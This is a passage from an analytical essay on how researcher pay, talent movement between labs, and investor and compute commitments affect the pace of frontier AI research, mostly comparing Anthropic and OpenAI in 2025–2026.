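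OpenAI is harder to assess because fewer of its figures are public. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year across roughly 4,000 people, or about $6 billion in total. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports total spending of $34 billion from the company's audited accounts. OpenAI told shareholders that share awards cost more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, over twice as much as a year before, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (Long, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information.

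| | Anthropic, July–September 2026 | OpenAI, January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of share awards | $1.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Share awards as a portion of revenue | 6% | 40% |
| Employees | 5,300 | about 4,000 in late 2025 |
| Share awards per employee per month | $69,000 | about $190,000 |

If OpenAI had grown to 5,000 employees by then, the last figure would be about $150,000, still more than twice Anthropic's. OpenAI would have needed over 11,000 employees for the two figures to match. But OpenAI was already worth far more than Anthropic when it made many of its grants, so each dollar of recorded cost may have brought its employees a much smaller gain. OpenAI's higher recorded cost is therefore weak evidence that its researchers had more to gain from success.

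Anthropic could easily afford these sums. Its employee compensation fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yang. EconoTimes reports that the company spent almost three times as much on computing and infrastructure as on people in the first half of 2026.

### Superstars

The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that very small differences in ability produce very large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and a larger number of slightly worse people cannot replace the best one. A researcher who earns a hundred times as much as another may therefore be only slightly better.

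Musicians meet both conditions. A recording can reach any number of listeners at almost no extra cost, and someone who wants to hear a favourite singer won't be satisfied with two others. Plumbers don't meet the first condition, because they can mend only one sink at a time. Epoch AI found a matching pattern in American earnings data, where actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

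AI researchers seem to meet both conditions as well. One improvement to a model can reach all of its users, and ChatGPT has close to a billion. Hiring more researchers also may not make up for lacking a better one. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab with enough chips for ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher learns something from three of them and a very good one from two. A second very good researcher may only get the same two insights as the first. The exceptional researcher is only one and a half times as productive, but the lab has no other way to get the third insight.

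Suppose, hypothetically, that a lab has revenue of $50 billion a year, and its best researcher's choice of experiments makes that revenue 0.2% higher than the next-best candidate's would. The difference is worth $100 million a year, and rival labs in the same position could bid the researcher's pay up to nearly that amount. The next-best candidate, who has many equals, earns $1 million. The best researcher then earns almost a hundred times as much, although the difference in ability would be barely noticeable on most days.

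Competition between labs can push pay higher still. If the first lab to automate most human work could earn trillions of dollars a year, even a slightly better chance of being first would be worth an enormous salary. Epoch AI suggests this may explain offers like the $100 million packages Meta reportedly made in 2025. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams, so labs pay them for more than research ability.

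Nobody has a good measure of that ability, so the superstar explanation is hard to test. It also doesn't rule out large differences in ability. Epoch AI notes that if good research takes several separate skills whose effects multiply, a few people will be far better than the rest, and pay would look much the same. The argument does show that pay gaps are poor evidence about ability, and therefore about how much faster a lab would go with a few more exceptional people.

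High pay offers may also move researchers between labs more than they increase the amount of research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that American government spending on research raised the wages of scientists and engineers considerably, because their number could not grow quickly. He calculated that estimates ignoring this effect might overstate the benefit of such spending by 30 to 50%. Even fewer people have led a frontier training run. High pay can draw mathematicians and physicists into AI over several years, but in any given year it mostly determines which labs researchers work for.

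### Rewarding what is easy to measure

What a pay package rewards also depends on what the lab can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), and their model can be simplified to a few lines of algebra.

A researcher divides effort between benchmark gains, x, which the lab can measure, and safety work, y, which it cannot. The researcher finds both kinds of work worthwhile and gets a satisfaction of 1 from each unit of either. The lab adds a bonus of b for each unit of x. Effort is tiring, and its cost to the researcher is

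x²/2 + y²/2 + cxy

where c, between 0 and 1, measures how far effort on one task makes the other harder, for instance because both need the same hours of concentration. The researcher chooses x and y to make (1 + b)x + y minus this cost as large as possible. Setting the gain from a little more of each kind of effort equal to its cost gives two equations:

1 + b = x + cy

1 = y + cx

and solving them gives

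x = (1 + b − c) / (1 − c²)

y = (1 − c − cb) / (1 − c²)

The bonus b raises x and lowers y. If c is 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Bonus per unit of benchmark work (b) | Benchmark effort (x) | Safety effort (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

The researcher splits effort evenly with no bonus but stops safety work altogether with a bonus of 1, despite caring about it as much as before. Someone who saw only the second case might wrongly conclude that the researcher had never cared about safety. If c is 0, effort on one task takes nothing away from the other, so the bonus does not divert effort from safety work.

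The lab may lose from this too. The bonus of 0.5 doubles benchmark effort, adding 0.67 units, but reduces safety work by 0.33 units. If the lab values a unit of safety work at more than twice a unit of benchmark work, it is better off paying a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many jobs have fixed pay even when employers could measure part of the output.

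Slow, uncertain capabilities research is in the same position as safety work. A better score on a coding test shows up within days, whereas a new way of training may take two years and then fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the researcher. In the model, luck also lowers the best bonus, because employees dislike risk. If there is only one task, each unit of effort is worth 1 to the lab, and effort x costs the employee x²/2, the best bonus per unit of measured result is 1/(1 + rn), where r is the employee's dislike of risk and n is the variance of the measured result around the true effort. The lab should therefore pass on half of the value to the employee if rn is 1, and a tenth if rn is 9. This gives a lab reason to offer weak bonuses for exploratory work, but if it offers strong ones for benchmark results, researchers will move from exploratory work to benchmarks. Capability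 would then rise faster this year, but the lab would perhaps lose discoveries that would have raised it in three years.

Labs have some ways to keep benchmark bonuses from drawing researchers away from safety work. They can measure safety work better, although a researcher with a bonus for passing safety tests may learn to pass them without making the model safer. They can also assign safety and capabilities work to different people, which Holmström and Milgrom recommend when one task is much easier to measure than the other. A safety researcher on a flat salary then has no benchmark bonus to chase. The same problem can still affect whoever allocates staff and chips to the teams, because that person may have a bonus too.

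### Does this kind of pay speed up research?

The best-known study of pay for industrial research is *Innovation and Incentives* (2007), by Josh Lerner and Julie Wulf. It combined a confidential pay survey with patent records to examine the heads of research at large American companies from the late 1980s to the late 1990s. In companies with a central research organisation, those that gave the head of research more long-term incentives, such as share options and restricted stock, went on to get patents that later inventors cited more often. Long-term incentives also had a weaker link with the number of patents and their originality. Short-term incentives such as annual bonuses had no apparent relation to any of these measures.

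The central organisation matters because its head could decide what the whole company worked on. The finding is therefore most relevant to a lab's chief scientist, and applies much less clearly to a researcher on a team of thirty. Companies also didn't assign pay at random, so those that expected their research to go well may have offered more shares, or the shares may have attracted better research heads. Patent citations measure how important the work was, not how quickly it arrived.

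The evidence on time horizons is better. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. National Institutes of Health grants fund specific projects, with less freedom and less forgiving reviews. The study matched Hughes scientists with others who had won similar early-career prizes. The Hughes scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before their appointment. The programme gave generous funding as well as freedom, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole effect.

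*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso, 2013) isolated the effect of pay in an experiment. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They started with a recipe and location that made a modest profit, and could either adjust these slightly or try something quite different. One group got a fixed wage, another got half of the profits from every round, and a third got half of the profits from only the last ten. The third group explored more and found the best strategy most often, because early failures did not reduce their pay and they could profit later from what they learned. The threat of early dismissal weakened this effect, which supports OpenAI's reason for dropping its vesting cliff.

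Shares that vest over four years resemble the third group's contract. On this evidence, a lab that wants discoveries should delay rewards, forgive failures and avoid quarterly targets. But the evidence comes from studies of lemonade stands and biology grants, and conditions differ at a frontier lab, where a researcher may have to wait weeks for enough chips to try anything. No published study seems to compare similar AI teams on different pay. DeepSeek has stayed fairly close to the frontier despite its lower pay, so very high pay does not appear necessary for following closely, though it might still be necessary for leading.

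### Speed, caution or staying

A single employee's shares are a weak reward for effort because the company is so large. A researcher with $10 million of Anthropic stock at the offering price owns about one part in 110,000 of the company. If the researcher makes a discovery that adds $1 billion to Anthropic's value, those shares gain about $9,000, which is roughly what Anthropic spends on an average employee in two or three days. Working harder may still raise the researcher's pay, but mainly because a manager notices and recommends a larger grant next year, and the manager has to judge by what is visible.

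Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer tested the same reasoning on ordinary companies in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2005). They calculated how large option grants to middle managers should be if companies used them to encourage effort, to keep people, or to attract employees optimistic about the company. Actual grants did not fit the first explanation but were consistent with the other two. In *Non-Executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation* (2015), Xin Chang and colleagues found that companies with more options for ordinary employees did produce more innovation, particularly where employees had less opportunity to free-ride on one another's work. They attributed most of the effect to employees being more willing to take risks, since an option holder gains when the share price rises and can lose no more than the option's value when the price falls.

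For most researchers, equity mainly rewards joining and staying. Keeping researchers can speed up work, since their team doesn't have to explain its code to replacements, but someone who stays only for the next vesting date may not contribute much.

The few people who decide when a lab trains or releases a model stand to gain or lose enough money to influence the decision. Their equity rewards caution about anything that might ruin the company, but not about any further harm the same event would do to others. Suppose a lab worth $1.1 trillion is considering an early release, again with invented numbers. Success would add $200 billion to its value and failure would destroy the company. With a 20% chance of failure, shareholders would lose $60 billion on average by going ahead, so they would do better to wait. With a 1% chance, they would gain $187 billion on average, so they would do better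 to go ahead. If failure would also do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else, the 1% risk would cost outsiders $500 billion on average. The shareholders' calculation would stay the same unless courts or regulators would make the company pay before the damage was done.

Employees who hold shares in only one lab also stand to lose money if a rival gets ahead. Someone who owned equal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain little when one took customers from another, and might even prefer all three to spend less on racing. An employee whose wealth is nearly all in one of them has the opposite interest, even if they don't want the money for themselves. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the enormous sums that Anthropic's listing will bring to charities. An employee who has promised shares to a charity can do more good, by their own standards, if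 the share price rises.

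## How recruitment and job changes spread know-how between labs

When a lab outbids a rival for a researcher, the total number of researchers stays the same, but the move can still change the pace of research because the researcher knows what the old lab tried and how it turned out. Economists use the term "knowledge spillover" for know-how that passes from one organisation to another without full payment. Such moves may speed up the whole industry or help only the new employer, depending on what researchers take with them and what their old teams lose.

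### Five routes into a lab

Labs hire some people straight from university. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses career profiles, found that twelve large American technology companies hire about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. Chinese companies compete hard for the best graduates. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent each make special offers to a few dozen of them, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report with interviews by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. One doctoral student who joined ByteDance in 2026 described a package of 6 million yuan (about $830,000) a year.

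Labs also recruit professors. Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University in December 2013 to set up its AI laboratory, and he kept a part-time post at the university.

AI labs sometimes hire researchers directly from rivals, which is known as poaching. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, announced he was moving from DeepMind to Anthropic.

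A company can also buy a start-up mainly for its staff, a deal known as an acquihire. Nvidia got the team behind Essential AI this way, also in June 2026.

In a licence-and-hire deal, the larger company hires a start-up's founders and key staff and pays to license its technology, but leaves the start-up in existence. Chu (2025), in *Why The AI Race Hinges On Elite Talent*, notes that such deals may not trigger the protections investors normally have when a company changes hands. Google made one with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024. It paid $2.7 billion and got back Shazeer, a former employee who had co-founded the start-up, but kept him for less than two years. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, counts at least six similar deals, worth more than $40 billion in total, and reports that what remained of Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The opening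 bid for part of its remaining technology licences was $20 million. The technology was two years older by then, which explains some of the drop from $2.7 billion, but Google was probably paying mostly for the people.

### Who moves where

The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki left out managers, interns and non-technical staff, and probably missed some people with no public profile. An earlier report on retention by SignalFire (2025) counted how many employees who joined between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

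| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires per departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 3 in 2025 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | not reported |
| Employees still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |

A fast-growing lab can make many hires per departure even if its staff leave at the same rate as staff elsewhere. But growth does not explain all of Anthropic's lead. With 152% annual growth and 22 hires per departure, Anthropic's departures in a year equal about 7% of its staff at the start of that year. The same calculation gives 21% for OpenAI. If OpenAI had lost people at that rate while growing as fast as Anthropic, it would have made about eight hires per departure. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages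 since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone.

宁明亮Seerning relays another set of figures, from People in AI, which searches LinkedIn profiles for keywords. In the year to August 2026, Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and the median researcher had been there for 0.8 years. Growth alone could explain that short tenure, since a lab that grows 150% every year and never loses anyone would have a median tenure of about nine months. More surprisingly, nearly three quarters of the researchers had joined within the year. If a lab starts with 100 researchers and ends with 250, of whom 185 are new, only 65 of the original 100 remain. Zeki's data suggest a much smaller loss. Some of the researchers who seem to have left may have changed job titles rather than employers, and so dropped out of the keyword search.

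People in AI also found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in that year and lost 785. Zeki's ratio of three hires per departure covers an earlier period and includes engineers, so both figures may be right.

DeepMind's hiring position has weakened. Zeki found that it made about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023, six times the current ratio. Over the latest year, a quarter of the people who left DeepMind joined Anthropic, while 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The exchange with Anthropic was even more lopsided a year earlier, when SignalFire found that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way (Fortune, 2025). That gap was partly because DeepMind had more people who could leave.

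DeepMind probably gained more language-model specialists than it lost, although their share of the staff may have fallen. Zeki describes a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But if two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost.

Counts like these also weight everyone equally. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, followed Jumper to Anthropic. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a start-up called Discovery Loop.

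Start-ups also lose people to larger companies. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta later that year. In January 2026 three members of the founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. By April Meta had hired five founding members, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026). Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* recounts that Lilian Weng then became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought the January departures were mostly about money.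 They add that start-ups may struggle to get enough chips, and that Thinking Machines had released only one product.

In China, nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's model-building team, Seed, in about a year. Roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, and a smaller group went to Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) takes these counts from Chinese media. It also reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, left to start a company. Tencent also lost people, including a chief research scientist who stayed less than nine months. One recruiter said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had kept their staff far better. Nobody has published a departure rate for these companies, so it is unclear how large a share of Seed left.

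*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, using about 535 million employment records. The top tenth of recruiting firms took 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But the firms at the centre of the network changed often. In the United States, 73% kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network for other kinds of work. The data cover every industry that employs AI staff and stop in 2022, before most of the moves described here.

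### What a researcher takes along

Researchers call the full set of choices behind a model its "recipe". These choices include the model's size, the mix of data, the order of training stages and many small tricks. Labs find a good recipe by trial and error. 36Kr reports that a complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, and sometimes more than 100 million ($14 million). Most failures never appear in a paper, but the people who ran the experiments remember them.

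Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten plausible ways to stop a large training run from going wrong, and only one works. Each test costs $10 million and takes two weeks. A lab that starts from nothing will need 5.5 tests on average, which cost $55 million and take 11 weeks. If the lab first hires someone who brings no documents and may not know which method works, but whose old team saw six of the methods fail, only four remain. The lab then needs 2.5 tests on average, which saves $30 million and six weeks.

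A recruit from a rival may add a lot even if extra researchers add little without more computing power, because knowing which experiments to skip has the same effect as having more chips. That could make poaching worthwhile for a lab that already has more ideas than it can test.

36Kr reports two cases. Zhou Chang, who had worked on training models with images and text at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024. 36Kr credits his move with a quick breakthrough that led to Seedance, ByteDance's video model. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, moved to Moonshot in 2026 and is listed as a Kimi K3 author. At Moonshot he worked on training models to write code, which was Zhipu's strength. Both accounts come from people in the industry, and nobody can say how ByteDance or Moonshot would have done without these recruits.

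Some know-how spreads before anyone changes jobs. According to the same report, candidates describe their team's methods in interviews, which have become the most common way for technical details to leak.

Axios reports that the most sought-after researchers also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and the ability to recruit others. Judgement is harder to pass on than a list of failed experiments, which may be useless at a company with different data and software.

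Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure the effect across ordinary businesses by tracing AI workers' moves among more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies that hired from heavy investors in AI became slightly more productive. A 10% increase in exposure to other firms' AI investment was associated with about 0.05% more output, which is a lot per person because AI workers made up only 0.2% of the workforce. Almost all of the gain came from hiring from companies with few layers of management or a habit of quick experiments. Better companies may attract better recruits, so Wang and colleagues also used differences in state employment law that affect hiring but should not affect productivity directly, and they also found a positive effect this way. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models, so the size of the effect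 is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

When know-how passes from a leading lab to one behind it, the follower improves without raising the best available capability. The transfer speeds up the industry only if the follower uses the time and chips it saves to do something new.

Suppose two labs can each run ten large experiments a year, and six of the ten are the same at both. Together they run 14 different experiments. If people moved between the labs often enough for each to know what the other had tried, they could run 20, about 43% more. That is the most the industry could gain in this example. If the lab that is behind uses the experiments it no longer has to repeat to copy the leader's product more quickly, it doesn't advance the frontier itself, though it may push the leader to work faster.

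When a researcher changes labs, the old lab usually keeps its recipe, because the colleagues who stay behind know it too, but it loses the researcher's judgement and working hours to the new lab. That transfer can still speed up research if the researcher gets more chips or a better problem to work on, as people who left Thinking Machines for OpenAI may have done.

Some recruitment serves mainly to weaken a competitor, and could be worth the money even if the recruits achieved nothing in their new jobs. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman suspected that OpenAI had seen a chance to spoil Thinking Machines' fundraising. An employee at a large Chinese company told 36Kr that the company had listed its competitor's ten most important people and tried to hire each of them, offering to find investors for those who preferred to start their own business.

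A firm's private gains from hiring are a poor measure of progress in AI research. Li and colleagues found that a firm one standard deviation more central in the network of AI job moves had a market value about 2.3% higher the following year, after adjusting for the size of its workforce. Investors would pay more for such a firm whether it had made new discoveries or taken them from a rival.

### Non-compete agreements

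A non-compete agreement bars employees from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. Laws on these agreements vary by place and occasionally change, so researchers can use these differences to study job moves that companies did not choose.

Michigan refused to enforce non-compete agreements until 1985, when it repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to track when inventors changed employers. They compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce the agreements, so that nationwide trends would cancel out, and adjusted for swings in Michigan's car industry. Relative to the other states, Michigan inventors' mobility fell by about 8% after the repeal. It fell more sharply for inventors whose skills were specific to one firm and for specialists in narrow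 technical fields, a description that fits people who know how to carry out very large training runs.

The Michigan study shows that non-competes keep people in place, but not that knowledge stays with them. Almeida and Kogut (1999) provide better evidence of that in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*. They looked at which later patents cited important semiconductor patents and found that in some regions, especially Silicon Valley, local inventors drew on one another's work unusually often. They then followed the careers of major patent holders and found that engineers' moves between firms influenced this local transfer of knowledge. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, since an inventor may cite a patent for legal reasons without having learned anything from it. Repeating the study on AI labs would be difficult because they keep many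 of their methods secret instead of patenting them.

California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, bans non-competes almost entirely, so researchers can move straight to a rival, although trade secrets remain protected. English courts will enforce a non-compete if its length and scope are reasonable, and employers can put departing staff on "garden leave", paying them to stay at home during their notice period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year. FutureSearch, which publishes AI-generated forecasts, assumes delays of six to 12 months for people leaving large labs, though that is weak evidence of what contracts contain.

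A researcher who spends a year on garden leave before joining another lab will still have good judgement, but their knowledge of training methods will be out of date. On Epoch AI's index, the best models now improve by more in a year than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.

Non-competes have not protected DeepMind's dominance in hiring. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, and Mistral and Anthropic had gained the most. This does not show that non-competes fail to retain staff, because a company's share of hires can fall when others open offices nearby. Non-competes may also put some people off joining. After Michigan began enforcing them, inventors tended to leave for states that did not, especially the inventors whose work had the most influence. Ambitious researchers in London have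 the same reason to prefer San Francisco.

### What the movement costs

Departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. A ByteDance employee told 36Kr that Seed deliberately keeps two teams with similar abilities in its most important research areas, so that work could continue even if a competitor hired one whole team. The drawback is that the second team's members could otherwise be working on something new.

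Recruiting also takes staff. SignalFire found that human resources and recruiting staff make up 9.2% of employees at six frontier labs, a higher share than at large technology companies. At that rate, a lab with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would have nearly 500 people in those roles.

Labs respond to leaks by publishing less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Zeki's researchers noticed that DeepMind's hiring began to worsen around the same time, and think the rules made it less attractive to people who want to publish. If they are right, DeepMind kept some know-how out of journals but lost more through resignations. DeepMind was also pushing to build products for Google at the time, which several current and former employees gave as a reason for the departures.

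Hiring from another company can also lead to a lawsuit. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. If Apple wins, other labs might tell recruits not to discuss their previous work. Less know-how would then spread between labs, even where the law lets people change jobs freely.

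Universities lose teachers when labs hire professors. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the University of Rochester counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018 (*Measurement in AI Policy*, 2020). They then studied AI start-ups founded by graduates of those universities, a sample of 363 entrepreneurs and 177 companies. After AI professors left, graduates founded fewer and weaker start-ups, which raised less early funding. Gofman and Jin interpret this effect as causal. They did not measure what the professors achieved in their new jobs, so the study doesn't show what industry gained from hiring them.

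Professors who moved to industry might have done different work if they had stayed in academia. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 years of papers and found that industry teams were several times more likely to produce record-setting models, while academic teams were several times more likely to write unconventional papers. The best academics may be unconventional wherever they work, and *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that companies tend to hire academics whose papers already have high impact. Even so, a professor who moves to a lab that has to ship a product probably has less freedom to try unconventional ideas.

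### Faster or slower

Job changes probably speed up research overall, mostly by helping labs that are behind. The knowledge a researcher brings can save the new lab months of expensive experiments, and the old lab keeps that knowledge too. The departure disrupts the old team, but usually only until someone else has learned the job. None of the studies measures this trade-off at frontier labs, and the closest evidence, from semiconductors, is more than 25 years old.

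Free movement between labs could in theory also slow research by discouraging investment, but this does not seem to have happened. A lab has less reason to pay for a $10 million experiment if a rival can learn the result by hiring one of the people who ran it. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have greatly increased their spending on computing, even though both are based in California, where they cannot stop employees from leaving for each other.

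Job moves between labs probably speed up frontier research only modestly, because labs also learn from published papers and each other's released models. Several labs reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Stopping all job moves would slow this copying but not end it. The damage to universities from losing good teachers slows research, but this takes longer to appear because the students they would have taught would have reached a lab perhaps five or ten years later.

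Job changes also limit what any one lab can achieve by slowing down. If Anthropic dropped a promising line of research, the researchers who believed in it could take it to a competitor within days, along with their knowledge of what doesn't work.

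## How investors, revenue and ownership affect the speed of research

A lab that slowed down might lose researchers, and it would still have to pay for the computing power it had ordered. Anthropic's orders run to 2045. Labs can order so far ahead because investors fund them in the expectation of growth. How much that expectation speeds up research depends on what the contracts require and on who has the power to make decisions that disappoint investors.

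### The capital loop

A lab has to pay for most of the computing power behind a new model before the model earns anything, so it raises money by promising growth. It then signs contracts for more computing power years in advance, because data centres take a long time to build and early orders are cheaper. It now needs the growth it promised to pay the bills. The most obvious way to get that growth is to train a better model, which takes more computing power.

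Amazon's deal with Anthropic in April 2026 combined several of these steps. According to the investment website inter.capital, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $20 billion of it tied to milestones. Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud within ten years. Amazon could therefore get back at least four times its new investment as revenue while keeping its shares.

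Ordering too little computing in advance was expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo reports that it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments that quarter, about half of the quarter's total, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. Together with the charge for matching employees' donations, this turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. That gives a finance director an obvious reason to order more in advance.

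Businesses that pay according to use supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many can leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend more than 80 times as much, mostly on computing.

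Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab expects revenue of $120 billion next year and commits to buying $60 billion of computing. It will have $60 billion left for everything else if the revenue arrives, but nothing if revenue is half as high. With that lower revenue, a lab that paid only for the computing it used might still have $30 billion left. Kahn quotes Anthropic telling investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," although the company also expects its growth rate to decline.

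These contracts may speed up research even when sales disappoint. If a lab must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, an extra experiment on idle chips costs almost nothing, so managers could give researchers the capacity customers didn't want. Research would benefit only while the lab could pay its bills. A lab short of cash would be more likely to resell the capacity, if its contracts allowed that, or use it for whatever might bring in customers soonest.

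Some commitments are firmer than others. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. According to inter.capital, a contract with SpaceX signed in May 2026, worth up to $45 billion, lets either side withdraw with 90 days' notice.

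### What the two labs earn and owe

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the total compute commitments from Anthropic's filing of 10 November. OpenAI publishes less. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That year-old figure seems to have included plans as well as binding orders. The Next Web reported OpenAI's results for the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra, which researches private companies, gives Anthropic's adjusted margin. Epoch AI estimated how fast both companies' computing bills are growing.

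| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Growth in spending on compute | 4× a year | 3× a year |
| Commitments | $900.9 billion, to 2045 | about $1.4 trillion over eight years (November 2025) |

The gap in revenue is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. Axios reported in October that counting them in full had raised an estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. If the same ratio applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion. The two companies' adjusted results may also leave out different costs, but the difference between those results is too large for this to explain much of it.

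Anthropic depends on investors far less than it used to. Zinner reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. That 55% comes to about $9.0 billion. Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, which is more than that total, so Kahn's figure probably includes researchers' pay. Kahn also reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion. Even if that was all computing, at least $6.6 billion of the $9.0 billion went to research and other uses, such as serving free users.

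OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 but had revenue of only $13.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder.

Anthropic's revenue would still have to grow a lot to keep up with its future computing bills. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. After September 2027, the bills average about $117 billion a year. To keep earning roughly two dollars for each dollar spent on computing, as it did in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $234 billion a year over that period, nearly three times its annualised revenue in October.

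### OpenAI's change from nonprofit to company

OpenAI had almost no revenue when it first needed this kind of money. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that depended on donations from Elon Musk and others. In 2024 Musk sued it, alleging that Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. OpenAI answered that Musk had supported plans for a for-profit company and was suing to help his own AI company, xAI. The trial in spring 2026 put some of the founders' private discussions on record.

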